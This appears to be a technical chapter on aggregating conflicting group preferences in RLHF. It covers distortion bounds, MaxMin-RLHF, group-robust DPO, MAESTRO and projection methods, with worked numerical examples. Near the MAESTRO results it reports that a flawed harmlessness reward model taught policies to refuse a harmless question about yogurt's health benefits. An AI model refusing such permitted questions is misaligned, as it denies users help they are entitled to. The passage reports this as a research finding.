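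Suppose a model scores answers on two features: the number of extra paragraphs and whether the answer cites a source. Everyone likes sources, but 60% of annotators like longer answers and 40% like shorter ones. They compare three answers: two extra paragraphs with a source, one extra paragraph with a source, and an answer with neither. The 60% prefer them in that order. The 40%, who care more about length than sources, prefer the reverse order. The best Bradley-Terry fit to the pooled comparisons gives each extra paragraph 0.27 points and a source zero.

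Suppose one answer is short and cites a source, while another is a paragraph longer and cites none. If the 60% value a source more than an extra paragraph, everyone prefers the short answer. The model still scores the longer one 0.27 points higher.

Ge and colleagues prove that a linear reward model can reverse a unanimous preference even when every annotator has ranked every response. The proof covers the Bradley-Terry loss and a broad class of other convex losses. Every linear rule that uses only majority verdicts can also violate unanimity, though they do construct a linear rule that always respects it. Halpern and colleagues report that later work extended the unanimity failure to richer reward models. These theorems show that such failures can happen, but not how often they do in deployed systems.

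### How much average welfare pooling can lose

A method can fail an axiom without reducing users' welfare much. Distortion measures the loss as the best attainable average welfare divided by the average welfare the method attains, in the worst case over preferences consistent with its data. A distortion of 1 means no loss, and a distortion of 2 means users could have had twice as much welfare on average in that worst case.

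Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, assume that each person's utility for a response lies between 0 and 1. Choices follow the Bradley-Terry formula, with each utility multiplied by a number s that measures how reliably people choose what they like better. (They write β for s, which is unrelated to the β of the KL penalty.) When each annotator gives one comparison and there are many possible responses, no method can guarantee a distortion below

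(s / 2) × (1 + e⁻ˢ) / (1 − e⁻ˢ)

Unlimited annotators would not improve this. Without a KL penalty, the distortion of pooled training is at most the square of the same quantity.

| s | Chance of choosing a response worth 1 over one worth 0 | Best guarantee for any method | Upper bound for pooled training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 2.53 | 6.42 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 5.00 | 25.0 |

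The guarantees get worse as people choose more reliably, because inconsistent choices help reveal how strong a preference is. Someone who nearly always picks the response they like better gives the same answer whether they like it slightly more or much more.

Gölz and colleagues prove the limit with a population much like groups A and B. At s = 5, suppose about 20% of users value one special response at 1 and all others at 0, while the remaining 80% value the special response at 0 and all others at 0.1. Against any other response, the minority almost always choose the special one and the majority choose it 38% of the time, so it is chosen 50% of the time overall. Every pair of responses therefore splits evenly, and no method can tell which response is special. Yet its average utility is 0.20, compared with 0.08 for each of the others.

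Halpern and colleagues report that, under mild structural conditions, asking each annotator for two comparisons instead of one is enough to recover the distribution of preference types.

One alternative to pooling, Nash learning from human feedback, trains a policy to win at least half its comparisons against any other policy that the KL limit allows. Gölz and colleagues show that it achieves the best possible guarantee on distortion, with or without that limit. They found that pooled training can do much worse, with distortion growing exponentially with s when the policy has to stay close to its starting point.

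Their construction uses three responses. At s = 10, almost everyone values c at 1, a at 0.1 and b at 0, while 2 people in 10,000 value only b. Both a and b nearly always lose to c, but b loses slightly less often because its few supporters choose it reliably. If c appears in the data about 25,000 times as often as a or b, these defeats dominate the fit, and b gets a higher score than a. If the starting policy also almost never produces c, the KL limit keeps c rare in the trained policy too. Between a and b, training then favors b, even though b has one five-hundredth of a's average utility.

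The example depends on annotators mostly judging a response that the model rarely gives. Gölz and colleagues left open what happens when the comparison data and the starting policy match. *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* (Oko, Ulichney and colleagues, 2026) has since answered that question, and its subtitle describes RLHF as "a decent utilitarian aligner". The paper studies pooled training with reward clipping, which cuts off extreme fitted rewards before they are used to train the policy. In a representative case, the distortion is of order s × B, ignoring logarithmic factors, where B bounds the logarithm of the ratio between how often a response appears in the data and how often the starting policy produces it. When the two distributions match, the distortion is of order s, the same as for the best possible method.

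The matched result in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) requires that both responses in each comparison be independent draws from the starting policy, that s be at least 1, and that the number of comparisons be unlimited. It matches the best method only up to a constant factor.

Exponential losses come from badly matched data, not from diverse preferences alone. In the lay summary of *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, Oko and colleagues describe the loss from a mismatch as relatively moderate unless the mismatch is extreme. Trainers therefore have reason to collect comparisons on responses from the model they are about to train, and to be wary of reusing data that another model generated.

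However, the reassessment concerns average welfare, and a policy can do well on average while serving group B badly. Protecting a particular group requires a different objective, such as the max-min training that Chakraborty and colleagues propose, or guarantees for each group, like those of Brodkey and colleagues.

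## Training a model for the group it serves worst

Max-min training keeps a separate reward for each group and raises whichever is lowest. The best-known version is MaxMin-RLHF, which Chakraborty and colleagues proposed as a remedy for the accuracy that small groups lose under pooling. It looks for the policy that maximises

(lowest expected reward of any group) − β × KL(new policy ‖ starting policy)

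Each group's expected reward comes from a reward model fitted only to that group's comparisons. The KL penalty is the same for all groups, so it limits how far the policy moves without affecting which group is worst off. The formula does not include group size. Unlike projection onto target sets, it also has no threshold for a good enough reward, so training keeps raising the lowest reward even when every group would already be satisfied.

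### Sorting users and updating the policy

Comparisons rarely come with group labels, so MaxMin-RLHF infers the groups by expectation-maximisation, a procedure that alternates between guessing who belongs together and refitting a model to each guess. The trainer decides how many groups to look for, starts with one reward model for each, and repeats two steps until the groups settle:

1. For each user and each reward model, multiply together the Bradley-Terry probabilities of the choices that user made. Assign the user to the model with the highest product.
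2. Refit each reward model to the comparisons of the users now assigned to it.

Suppose a user made three choices. One reward model gives those choices probabilities of 0.7, 0.6 and 0.8, and the other gives them 0.4, 0.5 and 0.3. The products are 0.336 and 0.06, so the user is assigned to the first group. A user whose products were 0.336 and 0.335 would still be assigned entirely to the first group. The method needs a record of who made each comparison, and several comparisons from each person.

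Chakraborty and colleagues tested the sorting on 60 simulated users, half from each of two groups, and every user was in the right group after the fourth round. This was an easy case because one group wanted answers that a primary school pupil could follow, the other wanted answers that only a PhD student could, and the researchers knew there were two groups. Small groups are a further difficulty because a separate reward model for each has few comparisons to learn from. *SharedRep-RLHF* (2025) describes MaxMin-RLHF as the de facto framework for fairness between groups but finds its reward estimates inaccurate, and proposes learning the traits that groups have in common.

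Once the reward models are ready, training repeats another loop:

1. Estimate each group's expected reward under the current policy.
2. Pick the group with the lowest.
3. Update the policy to raise that group's reward, minus the KL penalty, using proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that changes a policy a little at a time.

To find the lowest reward, a trainer has to compare scores from reward models that have no common zero. Adding 100 to every score from group B's model would make group A the worst-off group throughout training. The trainer therefore has to put the scores on one scale first, for example by measuring each group's gain over the starting policy.

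### What the experiments found

In the GPT-2 experiment on film reviews, pooled training had produced positive but wordy text, while MaxMin-RLHF produced reviews that were both positive and short. This required little compromise because, in the data, the majority who wanted positive reviews barely cared about length, and the minority who wanted short ones barely cared about sentiment.

The experiment with Tulu2-7B used groups whose demands actually conflicted. The table gives each trained model's win rate (in per cent) against the original model, judged first by group A's standards and then by group B's. A ratio of 10:1 means group A supplied ten times as much data as group B.

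| Group A and group B | MaxMin-RLHF | Pooled, 1:1 | Pooled, 10:1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Primary school level, PhD level | 57.5, 60.0 | 56.0, 52.0 | 55.1, 45.1 |
| Concise, informative | 54.5, 56.0 | 53.7, 54.0 | 54.0, 46.0 |
| Friendly, unfriendly | 57.8, 55.6 | 55.9, 52.6 | 56.0, 45.0 |

With 50 prompts, a win rate near 50% has a standard error of about 7 percentage points, so its 95% margin of error is about ±14 points. In the first row, group B's win rate is 14.9 points higher with MaxMin-RLHF than with 10:1 pooling, which is only 1.5 times the standard error of that difference. Averaged over the three rows, the gain is 11.8 points, or about twice its standard error. This calculation understates the standard error because it treats the three tests as independent, although they share the same 50 prompts.

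The 10:1 comparison also changes both the balance of the data and the training method. MaxMin-RLHF learned its reward models from users split evenly between the groups, so the 1:1 column is the closer match. Moving from 10:1 to 1:1 pooling raises group B's average win rate by 7.5 points. Switching from 1:1 pooling to MaxMin-RLHF adds another 4.3 points, which could easily be chance. Most of the apparent benefit could therefore have come from balancing the data. However, balancing requires knowing which group each user belongs to, and the sorting step is one way to find out.

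Group A did not lose anything measurable, which is odd for groups with opposite demands. This is probably because the win rates compare each model with the original Tulu2-7B. A clearer or more accurate answer can beat the original by both groups' standards and still be far from either group's ideal.

### Why the policy can swing back and forth

Always training for the currently worst-served group can make the policy oscillate. In the bluntness example, the minimax setting was 5.5, halfway between group A's upper limit of 3 and group B's lower limit of 8. Suppose the trainer starts at 3 and moves one point at a time towards the group with the larger violation. The setting rises to 6, where group A's violation is 3 and group B's is 2, so the next step is back to 5. At 5, group B's violation is larger, so the setting returns to 6 and keeps alternating between 5 and 6.

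MaxMin-RLHF returns whichever policy it has when training stops. Here that would leave one group with a violation of 3, although 2.5 was possible for both. Smaller steps would narrow the swing between 5 and 6, and averaging the two would remove it by giving 5.5.

A developer can average policies by saving several versions of the model during training and picking one at random for each conversation. Each group's expected reward is then the average of what it gets from the saved versions. Averaging the networks' parameters instead would give a single model that is cheaper to run, but the guarantee for this method holds only if the training loss is convex in those parameters, which is not true for a whole language model.

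### Raising a group's weight gradually

Another remedy is to give every group a weight and gradually shift the weights towards the groups the model serves badly. Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, do this without fitting any reward models. They call their method GRPO, an abbreviation more often used for the unrelated group relative policy optimisation.

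Their starting point is direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a policy on comparisons directly. The policy that maximises reward minus the KL penalty has a known form, in which each response's starting probability is multiplied by exp(score/β) and the results are rescaled to add up to 1. Turning this around gives the score in terms of the policy:

score = β × log(new probability / starting probability) + a constant for the prompt

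The constant cancels when two responses to the same prompt are compared. If h is the log ratio for the chosen response minus the log ratio for the rejected one, the loss on a comparison is

−log(1 / (1 + exp(−βh)))

Before training, h is 0 and the loss is 0.69. If training doubles the chosen response's probability and halves the rejected one's, then with β = 1 the loss falls to 0.22.

Ordinary DPO minimises the average of this loss over all comparisons. Ramesh and colleagues minimise the largest group average, by way of the game between a trainer and an adversary that also solves the minimax problem for violations. Let λ be the adversary's weight for each group, N the total number of comparisons and n the number from the group in question. Each step of the algorithm works as follows:

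1. Draw a comparison at random from the whole dataset and compute its loss.
2. Multiply λ for that comparison's group by exp(η × loss × N/n), where η is a step size.
3. Rescale the weights so that they add up to 1.
4. Change the policy to reduce the loss, with the size of the change multiplied by λ × N/n.

The factor N/n corrects for differences in group size. A group with a tenth of the data appears in a tenth of the draws, so each of its draws gets a weight of ten.

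Suppose two groups start with equal weights, their average losses are 0.9 and 0.5, and η is 0.5. After one round that counts both groups' average losses, the weights are 55% and 45%. If the losses stayed the same for ten rounds, the weights would reach 88% and 12%.

Because the weights reflect accumulated losses, one unrepresentative batch hardly changes them. A rule that picks the worst group afresh each time can pick the wrong group because of such a batch. The KL penalty also steadies training. It ensures that a small change in the weights makes only a small change in the best policy, which lets the weights and the policy settle together. Suppose group A gains a point from a warm reply and group B gains a point from a blunt one, the starting policy uses each half the time, and β is 1. The best policy is warm 73% of the time for A alone, 27% for B alone, and 55% with weights of 60% on A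 and 40% on B.

Without that effect, gradual weights can make the swing worse. The bluntness example has a straight-line trade-off and no penalty. Suppose the weights start equal, η is 0.1, and each step moves the setting by the difference between the two weights. Starting from 3, the setting passes 5.5 on the fifth step and reaches 8 on the tenth before it turns back. Group B gained so much weight while it was worse off that the setting kept moving in B's direction after group A had become the worse-off group.

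Ramesh and colleagues prove a convergence theorem about the average of the parameters over T training steps. If the loss is convex, as it is when only the final layer of a language model is trained, the worst-group loss of this average exceeds the best possible by at most a constant divided by √T. The constant grows as the smallest group shrinks, so the same guarantee takes 25 times as many steps if that group supplies 1% of the data instead of 25%. However, the published algorithm returns the final parameters instead of the average. When training on real data, the researchers kept it stable by cutting the step size whenever the worst group's loss stopped improving.

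### Results on national opinions

Ramesh and colleagues first used synthetic data, with two groups and 300 comparisons. When the groups differed only in size, weighting each comparison by the inverse of its group's size achieved most of the improvement in the worst group's results. Adaptive weights helped much more when one group's preferences were also harder to learn. But on another version of the data, a variant of the method that uses a squared loss overfitted and gave the worst group larger reward errors than ordinary training did.

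The experiment on real data used GlobalOpinionQA, a collection of survey questions with the share of people in each country who chose each answer. Gemma-2B, a small language model, was trained on answers from five countries, with the number of questions per country ranging from 309 (China) to 712 (Japan). In each comparison, the preferred response was the country's most popular answer and the rejected one was a random other option. Over five runs, the squared-loss variant gave the worst-served country a lower loss and a higher accuracy than the same training without adaptive weights, and it narrowed the gap between countries.

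The adversary raised the weights of the second and fifth groups, which the model had predicted less well before this stage of training. If the groups are numbered in the order the paper lists the countries, these were Egypt and Japan, and Japan had the most data. The method gave more weight to countries that were hard to predict, which are not necessarily those with little data. The test set was a tenth of the data, about 71 questions for Japan and 31 for China, so differences of a few points in one country's accuracy mean little.

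These prompts also named the country whose opinion the model should give. A model can then answer one way for Egypt and another way for Japan, so neither country has to compromise. Ramesh and colleagues prove that when the prompt identifies the group and any policy is available, the worst-case objective has the same best policy as ordinary training. The countries compete only for the model's limited capacity and training time. The experiment is reasonable evidence that adaptive weights help a model learn difficult groups, but it does not test a compromise in which groups A and B must share one level of bluntness.

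Ramesh and colleagues acknowledge that the worst-case objective can lower average performance, and that it offers little when groups are balanced and about equally hard to learn. They suggest minimising a mixture:

(1 − χ) × weighted average loss + χ × largest group loss

This limits how far the adversary can shift the weights. If groups A and B have weights of 80% and 20% in the average and χ is 0.5, group B's effective weight can range from 10% to 60%. The researchers leave the choice of χ to future work.

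### An adversary over preference weights

Users may also disagree about how much each objective matters, and the possible weightings then form a continuous range instead of a short list of groups. In *Which Preferences to Train On?*, Lee, Cho and Park (2026) train one policy to follow a weighting stated in its prompt, such as "Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful". The reward is the corresponding weighted average of scores from separate reward models. Earlier methods of this kind drew the training weightings from a fixed distribution. In their method, MAESTRO, an adversary changes the distribution during training to favour the weightings that the current policy serves worst.

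A lemma explains why a fixed distribution can fail. Divide the possible weightings into an easy region and a hard region, where the hard one has a small probability ε of coming up in training. One policy earns u in the easy region and v in the hard one, with v no higher than u. Another earns Δ more in the easy region and Δ less in the hard one. The second policy's average is higher by

(1 − ε)Δ − εΔ = (1 − 2ε)Δ

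but its worst case is lower by Δ. So whenever the hard region has a probability below one half, the average favours the policy that sacrifices it. With u = 2, v = 1, Δ = 0.5 and ε = 0.05, the figures are these:

| | Easy region (95%) | Hard region (5%) | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First policy | 2.0 | 1.0 | 1.95 | 1.0 |
| Second policy | 2.5 | 0.5 | 2.40 | 0.5 |

At ε = 0.05, the loss in the hard region can be up to 19 times the gain in the easy one before the average gets worse. The lemma assumes that both policies are available, so it proves that optimizing an average can neglect a hard region, but not how often this happens in training.

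The adversary controls a Dirichlet distribution, a standard family of distributions over weights that add up to 1. With two objectives it has two parameters. Setting both to 1 makes every weighting equally likely, setting both to 5 favours even weightings, and setting both to 0.5 favours extreme ones. At each step, the adversary estimates how much the policy's average return would rise if a parameter a increased slightly. It calls this g and replaces a with

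a × exp(−ηg)

A parameter therefore shrinks if raising it would have made the policy's task easier. PPO then updates the policy on weightings drawn from the new distribution. In practice, the adversary scores responses roughly by their rank within a batch, so that an objective with numerically larger rewards does not dominate. Lee and colleagues call this update a heuristic, not an exact step on the minimax objective.

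If the adversary picked the single worst weighting, abrupt switching would return. Training would improve the policy at one weighting, then jump to another as soon as that one became the worst. A Dirichlet distribution with capped parameters instead spreads training over a neighbourhood of weightings. Raising the cap brings the objective closer to the true worst case but reduces the smoothing.

Lee and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B and compared MAESTRO with five other methods, including Bone Soups, which merges the parameters of separately trained models, and Panacea, which trains one model on a fixed distribution of weightings. The table gives the return at the worst-served of eleven weightings, then the average over all eleven. Each figure is a mean over five runs.

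| Objectives | MAESTRO | Bone Soups | Panacea |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless and helpful chat | 0.76, 1.32 | 0.41, 1.12 | 0.32, 0.77 |
| Humorous and helpful chat | 1.08, 1.51 | 0.67, 1.23 | 0.20, 0.77 |
| Concise and faithful summaries | −0.28, 0.60 | −0.18, 0.65 | −0.62, 0.67 |

On the chat tasks, MAESTRO had the best worst case and the best average, by margins much larger than the variation between runs. Training took about 9 hours on one graphics processor for the harmless and helpful task, compared with 102 hours to train a separate policy for each of the eleven weightings. On summaries, Bone Soups did better on both measures. The two reward models for that task ranked pairs of summaries almost independently of each other, whereas those for harmless and helpful chat disagreed on about three quarters of pairs. With so little conflict between the summary objectives, the adversary had no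 weighting to choose that was much harder than the others.

MAESTRO differs from Bone Soups and Panacea in more than its adversary, so a better test of the adversary replaced it with fixed Dirichlet distributions and changed nothing else. Of the three fixed distributions tested, the one with both parameters set to 5 did best on harmless and helpful chat but worst on humorous and helpful chat. The adversary matched or beat all three on both tasks, by a modest margin on the first and a large one on the second. This supports the claim that nobody can pick a good fixed distribution without knowing which weightings will be hard.

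The weightings with the lowest returns were near the middle of the range, where the objectives conflict most. Low returns there may reflect a difficult trade-off more than neglect in training, since no policy can be as harmless as a refusal and as helpful as a full answer. The returns also depend on the accuracy of the reward models. One harmlessness model, trained on a widely used dataset, gave high scores for refusing to answer a question about the health benefits of yogurt. Every method trained against it, including MAESTRO, learned to refuse harmless questions when the prompt put most of the weight on harmlessness.

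## Projection methods for demands that cannot all be met

Max-min training finds a compromise by repeatedly checking which group the model serves worst. A trainer who knows every group's constraint set can instead use projections to move towards the sets directly, if the sets are convex. The projection of a point onto a set is the point in the set nearest to it. In the bluntness example, group A accepts 0 to 3 and group B accepts 8 to 10, so the projection of 6 is 3 onto A's set and 8 onto B's.

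Engineers use projection methods for very large problems, such as reconstructing medical images and planning radiation treatment. They often start without knowing whether any point satisfies every constraint, so they need to know how a method behaves when none does. *On The Behavior of Subgradient Projections Methods for Convex Feasibility Problems* (Butnariu, Censor and colleagues, 2007) reports that projecting onto all the constraint sets at once and averaging the results usually converges to a least-squares compromise, while projecting onto them one after another ends in a cycle.

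### Averaging the projections

The first method finds the nearest point in every set, moves to the weighted average of those points, and repeats. With weights of 80% for A and 20% for B, and a starting bluntness of 0, it goes as follows:

| Round | Setting | Nearest point for A | Nearest point for B | New setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 8 | 1.6 |
| 2 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 8 | 2.88 |
| 3 | 2.88 | 2.88 | 8 | 3.90 |
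| 4 | 3.90 | 3 | 8 | 4 |

The method stops at 4, because the nearest points are still 3 and 8 and their weighted average is 4. This point is the q = 2 compromise, which minimises the weighted sum of squared violations. With equal weights the method would stop at 5.5.

No round can increase that sum. The method moves to the weighted average of the current nearest points, which is the setting with the smallest weighted sum of squared distances to them. Finding the new nearest points then cannot lengthen any of these distances.

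Censor and Zaknoon (2018), in *Algorithms and Convergence Results of Projection Methods for Inconsistent Feasibility Problems*, review the theorem behind this, which Combettes proved in 1994. It guarantees convergence to a least-squares point from any start if the sets are closed and convex and at least one of them is bounded. Without a bounded set, there may be no such point. Suppose one set is everything on or below a horizontal line, and the other is everything on or above a curve that approaches the line from above without touching it. Moving further along the curve always reduces the violations, so no point is best. This cannot happen on a bluntness scale from 0 to 30, because the scale is bounded.

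Some demands may be firm while others are open to compromise. Censor and Zaknoon describe a method by Combettes and Bondon that keeps the firm constraints and minimises the violation of the rest. In its simplest form, each round averages the projections as before and then projects the average onto the set that the firm constraints allow. If the developer caps bluntness at 3.5, each round moves the average of 4 back to 3.5, which is the least-squares setting under the cap.

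### Taking the groups in turn

The second method projects onto one set, then projects the result onto the next. The bluntness setting starts at 0, which group A accepts, then moves to 8 for group B, back to 3 for group A, to 8 again, and so on forever. After each projection, the group whose set was used last has a violation of zero and the other has a violation of 5, twice the minimax value. The method doesn't use the weights, so the cycle would be the same if group B were 1% of users.

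Fine-tuning a model until it satisfies one group, and then until it satisfies the next, is similar in structure to projecting onto each group's constraints in turn. Fine-tuning is not an exact projection, but a trainer who alternates this way should expect the result to depend on which group came last.

Cheney and Goldstein showed in 1959 that, with two sets, the cycle's two points are as close together as a point in one set and a point in the other can be. The midpoint between them is a worst-case compromise. At any setting, the two violations add up to at least the gap between the sets, so the larger is at least half the gap. At the midpoint, both are exactly half. In the example, the midpoint of 3 and 8 is 5.5.

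With three or more sets, the method still settles into a cycle if one of the sets is bounded, as Gubin, Polyak and Raik proved in 1967. But the cycle can now depend on the order in which the groups take turns. Suppose a group D accepts a bluntness of 5 to 6. The order A, D, B gives the cycle 3, 5, 8, while A, B, D gives 3, 8, 6. Changing only the order moves group D's point from one end of its range to the other.

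For decades, mathematicians wanted to know whether these cycles minimise some function. The length of the round trip, an obvious candidate, does not single them out. For A, D and B, it is 10 wherever D's point lies between 5 and 6, yet 5.5 is not part of either cycle. Baillon, Combettes and Cominetti (2011) proved in *There is no variational characterization of the cycles* that, in two or more dimensions, no function of the points has the cycles as its minimisers for every choice of three or more convex sets. This also rules out any function of the distances between the points.

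To prove this, suppose there were such a function, giving a score to every list of three points, one from each set, with cycles always scoring lowest. Let the first set contain only a point O, and let the third contain only E, one unit east of O. The second can be any convex set. From O, the method goes to the nearest point in the second set, then to E, then back to O. With O and E fixed, the lowest-scoring second point is therefore always the one nearest to O, whichever convex set it comes from. In two or more dimensions, this means the score depends only on the second point's distance from O, except at countably many distances at most. The same holds if W, one unit west of O, replaces E.

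Now let the third set be the whole segment from W to E, and let the second contain only 2E, a point two units east (or slightly further, if two is an exceptional distance). Four comparisons follow:

1. The cycle is O, 2E, E, so this list scores lower than O, 2E, W.
2. The list O, 2E, W scores the same as O, 2W, W, because 2E and 2W are equally far from O.
3. If the second set contains only 2W instead, the cycle is O, 2W, W, so this list scores lower than O, 2W, E.
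4. The list O, 2W, E scores the same as O, 2E, E, again because the distances are equal.

The list O, 2E, E would then have to score lower than itself, so there is no such function.

The theorem means that nobody can defend the cycle in general as the best outcome by some fixed standard, as they could a weighted or worst-case compromise. It doesn't rule out a function made to fit one particular group of sets. I would treat a cycle as a sign that the demands conflict, and pick the compromise some other way.

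Baillon and colleagues also give a fix. Each set has its own point, which moves in every round to the place in that set closest to the average of the other sets' points. Starting from the cycle 3, 5, 8, group A's point stays at 3 and group B's at 8, while group D's moves to 5.5, halfway between them. The three points then stop moving, and their average, 5.5, is the least-squares setting with equal weights.

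### Shrinking the steps

Another possible repair is to keep taking turns but go only part of the way each time. With groups A and B, the setting still ends in a cycle, but a narrower one:

| Share of the distance covered per turn | Setting after A's turn | Setting after B's turn |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 3 | 8 |
| 50% | 4.67 | 6.33 |
| 10% | 5.37 | 5.63 |

As the steps shrink, both numbers approach 5.5, the least-squares setting with equal weights. If A's steps were four times as large as B's, both would approach 4 instead.

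In 2001, de Pierro conjectured that as the steps shrink to zero, the cycle converges to a single least-squares point whenever one exists. Later work proved this for any two convex sets, for lines and planes, and for larger collections that meet a mild geometric condition. Cominetti, Roshchina and Williamson then showed that the conjecture is false in general, using three sets in three dimensions (*A Counterexample to De Pierro's Conjecture*, 2018).

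Two of the three sets are vertical line segments. The third lies inside an upright cylinder, and part of its edge zigzags between the cylinder's top and bottom infinitely many times, with the turns getting closer and closer together. The least-squares points form a vertical segment, so every height along it is equally good. As the steps shrink, the cycle follows the zigzag up and down without settling at one height.

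Even in the counterexample, the cycle closes in on the segment of least-squares points, so the sum of squared violations approaches its minimum, but the method does not settle on one of these equally good compromises. Censor and Zaknoon also describe a 2004 result on steps that shrink during a single run. If the steps tend to zero slowly enough and the settings stay bounded, the sum of squared violations converges to its minimum. If only one setting achieves that minimum, the method converges to it. A trainer who cares about the size of the violations can rely on small steps, but one who needs the same behaviour from every run also needs a tie-breaking rule.

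### Steering a policy towards a target set

All these methods assume that the trainer can set the behaviour directly and compute the nearest acceptable point. Neither assumption is realistic for a language model's policy, which assigns probabilities to an enormous number of possible responses. Xiong and Singh therefore apply projection to reward vectors, which have only one entry for each objective.

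Their target set contains the reward vectors whose weighted power mean reaches a threshold c:

(α₁z₁^p + α₂z₂^p + …)^(1/p) ≥ c

The rewards are z₁, z₂ and so on, and the α's are the weights on the objectives. The set is convex when p is at most 1, which covers every rule from the weighted average to the lowest reward. It is also closed upward, so raising any reward in an acceptable vector gives another acceptable vector.

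The method steers the average result of all the policies trained so far:

1. Estimate the average reward vector.
2. Find the nearest point of the target set. The difference between the two is the direction, and it gives the shortfall on each objective.
3. Train a policy to maximise the mix of rewards weighted in proportion to those shortfalls, minus the KL penalty.
4. Include the new policy in the average and repeat.

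The method is practical because step 3 is ordinary training on a single combined reward. The weights in that reward are never negative, because the nearest target point never has a lower reward on any objective than the current average. If it did, raising that reward to match the average would keep the point in the target set and bring it closer, so it could not have been the nearest.

Suppose a warm reply earns 1 for warmth and 0 for directness, a blunt reply earns 0 and 1, and the target is at least 0.5 for warmth and at least 0.8 for directness. No policy can reach this, because the two rewards always add up to 1 and the target needs 1.3. Leaving out the KL penalty and starting from a policy that is always warm, the first rounds are these:

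| Round | Average warmth, directness | Shortfalls | Next policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00, 0.00 | 0, 0.80 | Always blunt |
| 2 | 0.50, 0.50 | 0, 0.30 | Always blunt |
| 3 | 0.33, 0.67 | 0.17, 0.13 | Always warm |
| 4 | 0.50, 0.50 | 0, 0.30 | Always blunt |
| 5 | 0.40, 0.60 | 0.10, 0.20 | Always blunt |
| 6 | 0.33, 0.67 | 0.17, 0.13 | Always warm |

The policies keep switching between extremes, but their average approaches 35% warm and 65% blunt, and is within one percentage point after 100 rounds. Both shortfalls are then 0.15, and no achievable vector is nearer to the target. To get this result, a developer has to pick one of the trained policies at random for each conversation, because no single policy is a compromise. A KL penalty would make the individual policies less extreme.

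The idea of steering an average goes back to David Blackwell's 1956 work on repeated games with several payoffs. *Blackwell Approachability and Gradient Equilibrium are Equivalent* (2026) describes his algorithm, which finds a line, or its equivalent in more dimensions, that separates the average payoff from the target set. The player then chooses an action whose next payoff is certain to fall on the target's side. If the player can always find such an action, the average reaches the target in the long run. In the example, the line through the target's corner requires the rewards to add up to at least 1.3, so no such action exists. A method can then only bring the average as close to the target as possible.

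*An Online Multiobjective Policy Gradient for Long-run Average-reward Markov Decision Process* (2025) uses the same steering in reinforcement learning, for a target set that combines constraints on several objectives. It proves that the long-run distance to the target is limited by how badly Blackwell's condition fails, so if the target conflicts only slightly with what is possible, the long-run result stays close to it.

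In *Preference learning along multiple criteria* (2020), Bhatia, Pananjady and colleagues had already applied target sets to human preferences. They asked people to compare self-driving policies one criterion at a time. In one of their illustrations, 60% of people prefer a comfortable policy to a fast one overall, but a policy that uses each half the time beats both because it does acceptably on comfort and speed. A target set can express this by requiring, for example, that at least 40% of people be satisfied on each criterion.

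The "Blackwell winner" is the mixture of options that minimises the largest distance to the target set. That largest distance is taken over the rival options the mixture might face, whereas a worst case that protects a minority is taken over groups of people. In a user study, people preferred the Blackwell winner overall to the mixture chosen from overall comparisons alone.

### Avoiding a new training run each round

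Training a language model afresh for every direction would be expensive. Xiong and Singh avoid most of that cost by training one policy for each objective and then combining them. The combination relies on the exp(reward/β) form of the best policy, which direct preference optimisation also uses. If the weights add up to 1, the best policy for a mix of rewards gives each response a probability proportional to

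(probability under policy 1)^(weight 1) × (probability under policy 2)^(weight 2) × …

In the earlier example with β at 1, the policy trained only for warm replies was warm 73% of the time, and the one trained only for blunt replies was warm 27% of the time. Combining them with weights of 60% and 40% gives a policy that is warm 55% of the time, the same as training on the mixed reward. A new direction requires new exponents and reward estimates, but no new training.

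### Two goals for several groups

When there are several groups, each has its own target set, with its own weights on the objectives and its own threshold. Shapira and colleagues report that a logistic model can learn these weights from which objective people choose to give feedback on, without asking people for the weights directly.

The first goal, consensus, is to get as close as possible to the vectors that lie in every group's target set. Unlike the groups' ranges of bluntness, these sets overlap, because they are closed upward and so all contain any vector with high enough rewards on every objective. The demands conflict because no available policy achieves a vector in the overlap.

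The warmth example becomes a two-group problem if group A requires warmth of at least 0.5 and group B requires directness of at least 0.8. An always-warm policy satisfies A and an always-blunt one satisfies B, but no policy satisfies both. *Simultaneous Blackwell Approachability and Applications to Multiclass Omniprediction* (2026) proves that in repeated games, too, a player may be able to approach each of several sets separately but not all of them together.

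The vectors acceptable to both groups are those with at least 0.5 and 0.8, so the consensus policy is again warm 35% of the time. Group size doesn't affect this result, because adding ten more groups with B's target wouldn't change the set of vectors acceptable to everyone. Consensus therefore protects a small group from being outnumbered, but it also lets a small group with a very demanding target change the policy a lot.

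The second goal, malfare, measures the distance d from the reward vector to each group's target set separately and minimises

(w₁(d₁²)^q + w₂(d₂²)^q + …)^(1/q)

This is the family of compromises described earlier, but with squared distances, so q = 1 here corresponds to q = 2 there. At q = 1 the goal is weighted least squares, and the direction in each round is the weighted average of the steps to the groups' target sets. This resembles the averaging of projections in the bluntness example, but the trainer cannot move straight to the average and must instead find the best available policy in that direction. As before, a larger q brings the goal closer to minimax.

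With weights of 80% for group A and 20% for group B, the best policies are these:

| q | Share of warm replies | A's distance | B's distance | Rounds needed to halve the error bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 44% | 0.06 | 0.24 | 4 times as many |
| 2 | 38.4% | 0.12 | 0.18 | 16 times as many |
| 5 | 36.2% | 0.14 | 0.16 | 1,024 times as many |
| infinity | 35% | 0.15 | 0.15 | no bound |

The last column follows from Xiong and Singh's proof that the error after T rounds is at most of order T^(−1/(2q)). At q = 1 this bound is 1/√T, but at q = 5 it is one over the tenth root of T, and ten thousand rounds reduce the bound only to about 0.4 times its value after one round. Taking a q-th root has the same effect on a small error, since the fifth root of 0.01 is also about 0.4.

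The rate is an upper limit on the error, so actual training may converge much faster. But the guarantee is weakest for the values of q closest to minimax, the ones a trainer would pick to protect the worst-served group. A moderate q is a sensible choice. In the example, q = 5 leaves group B only about 0.01 further from its target than the minimax policy does.

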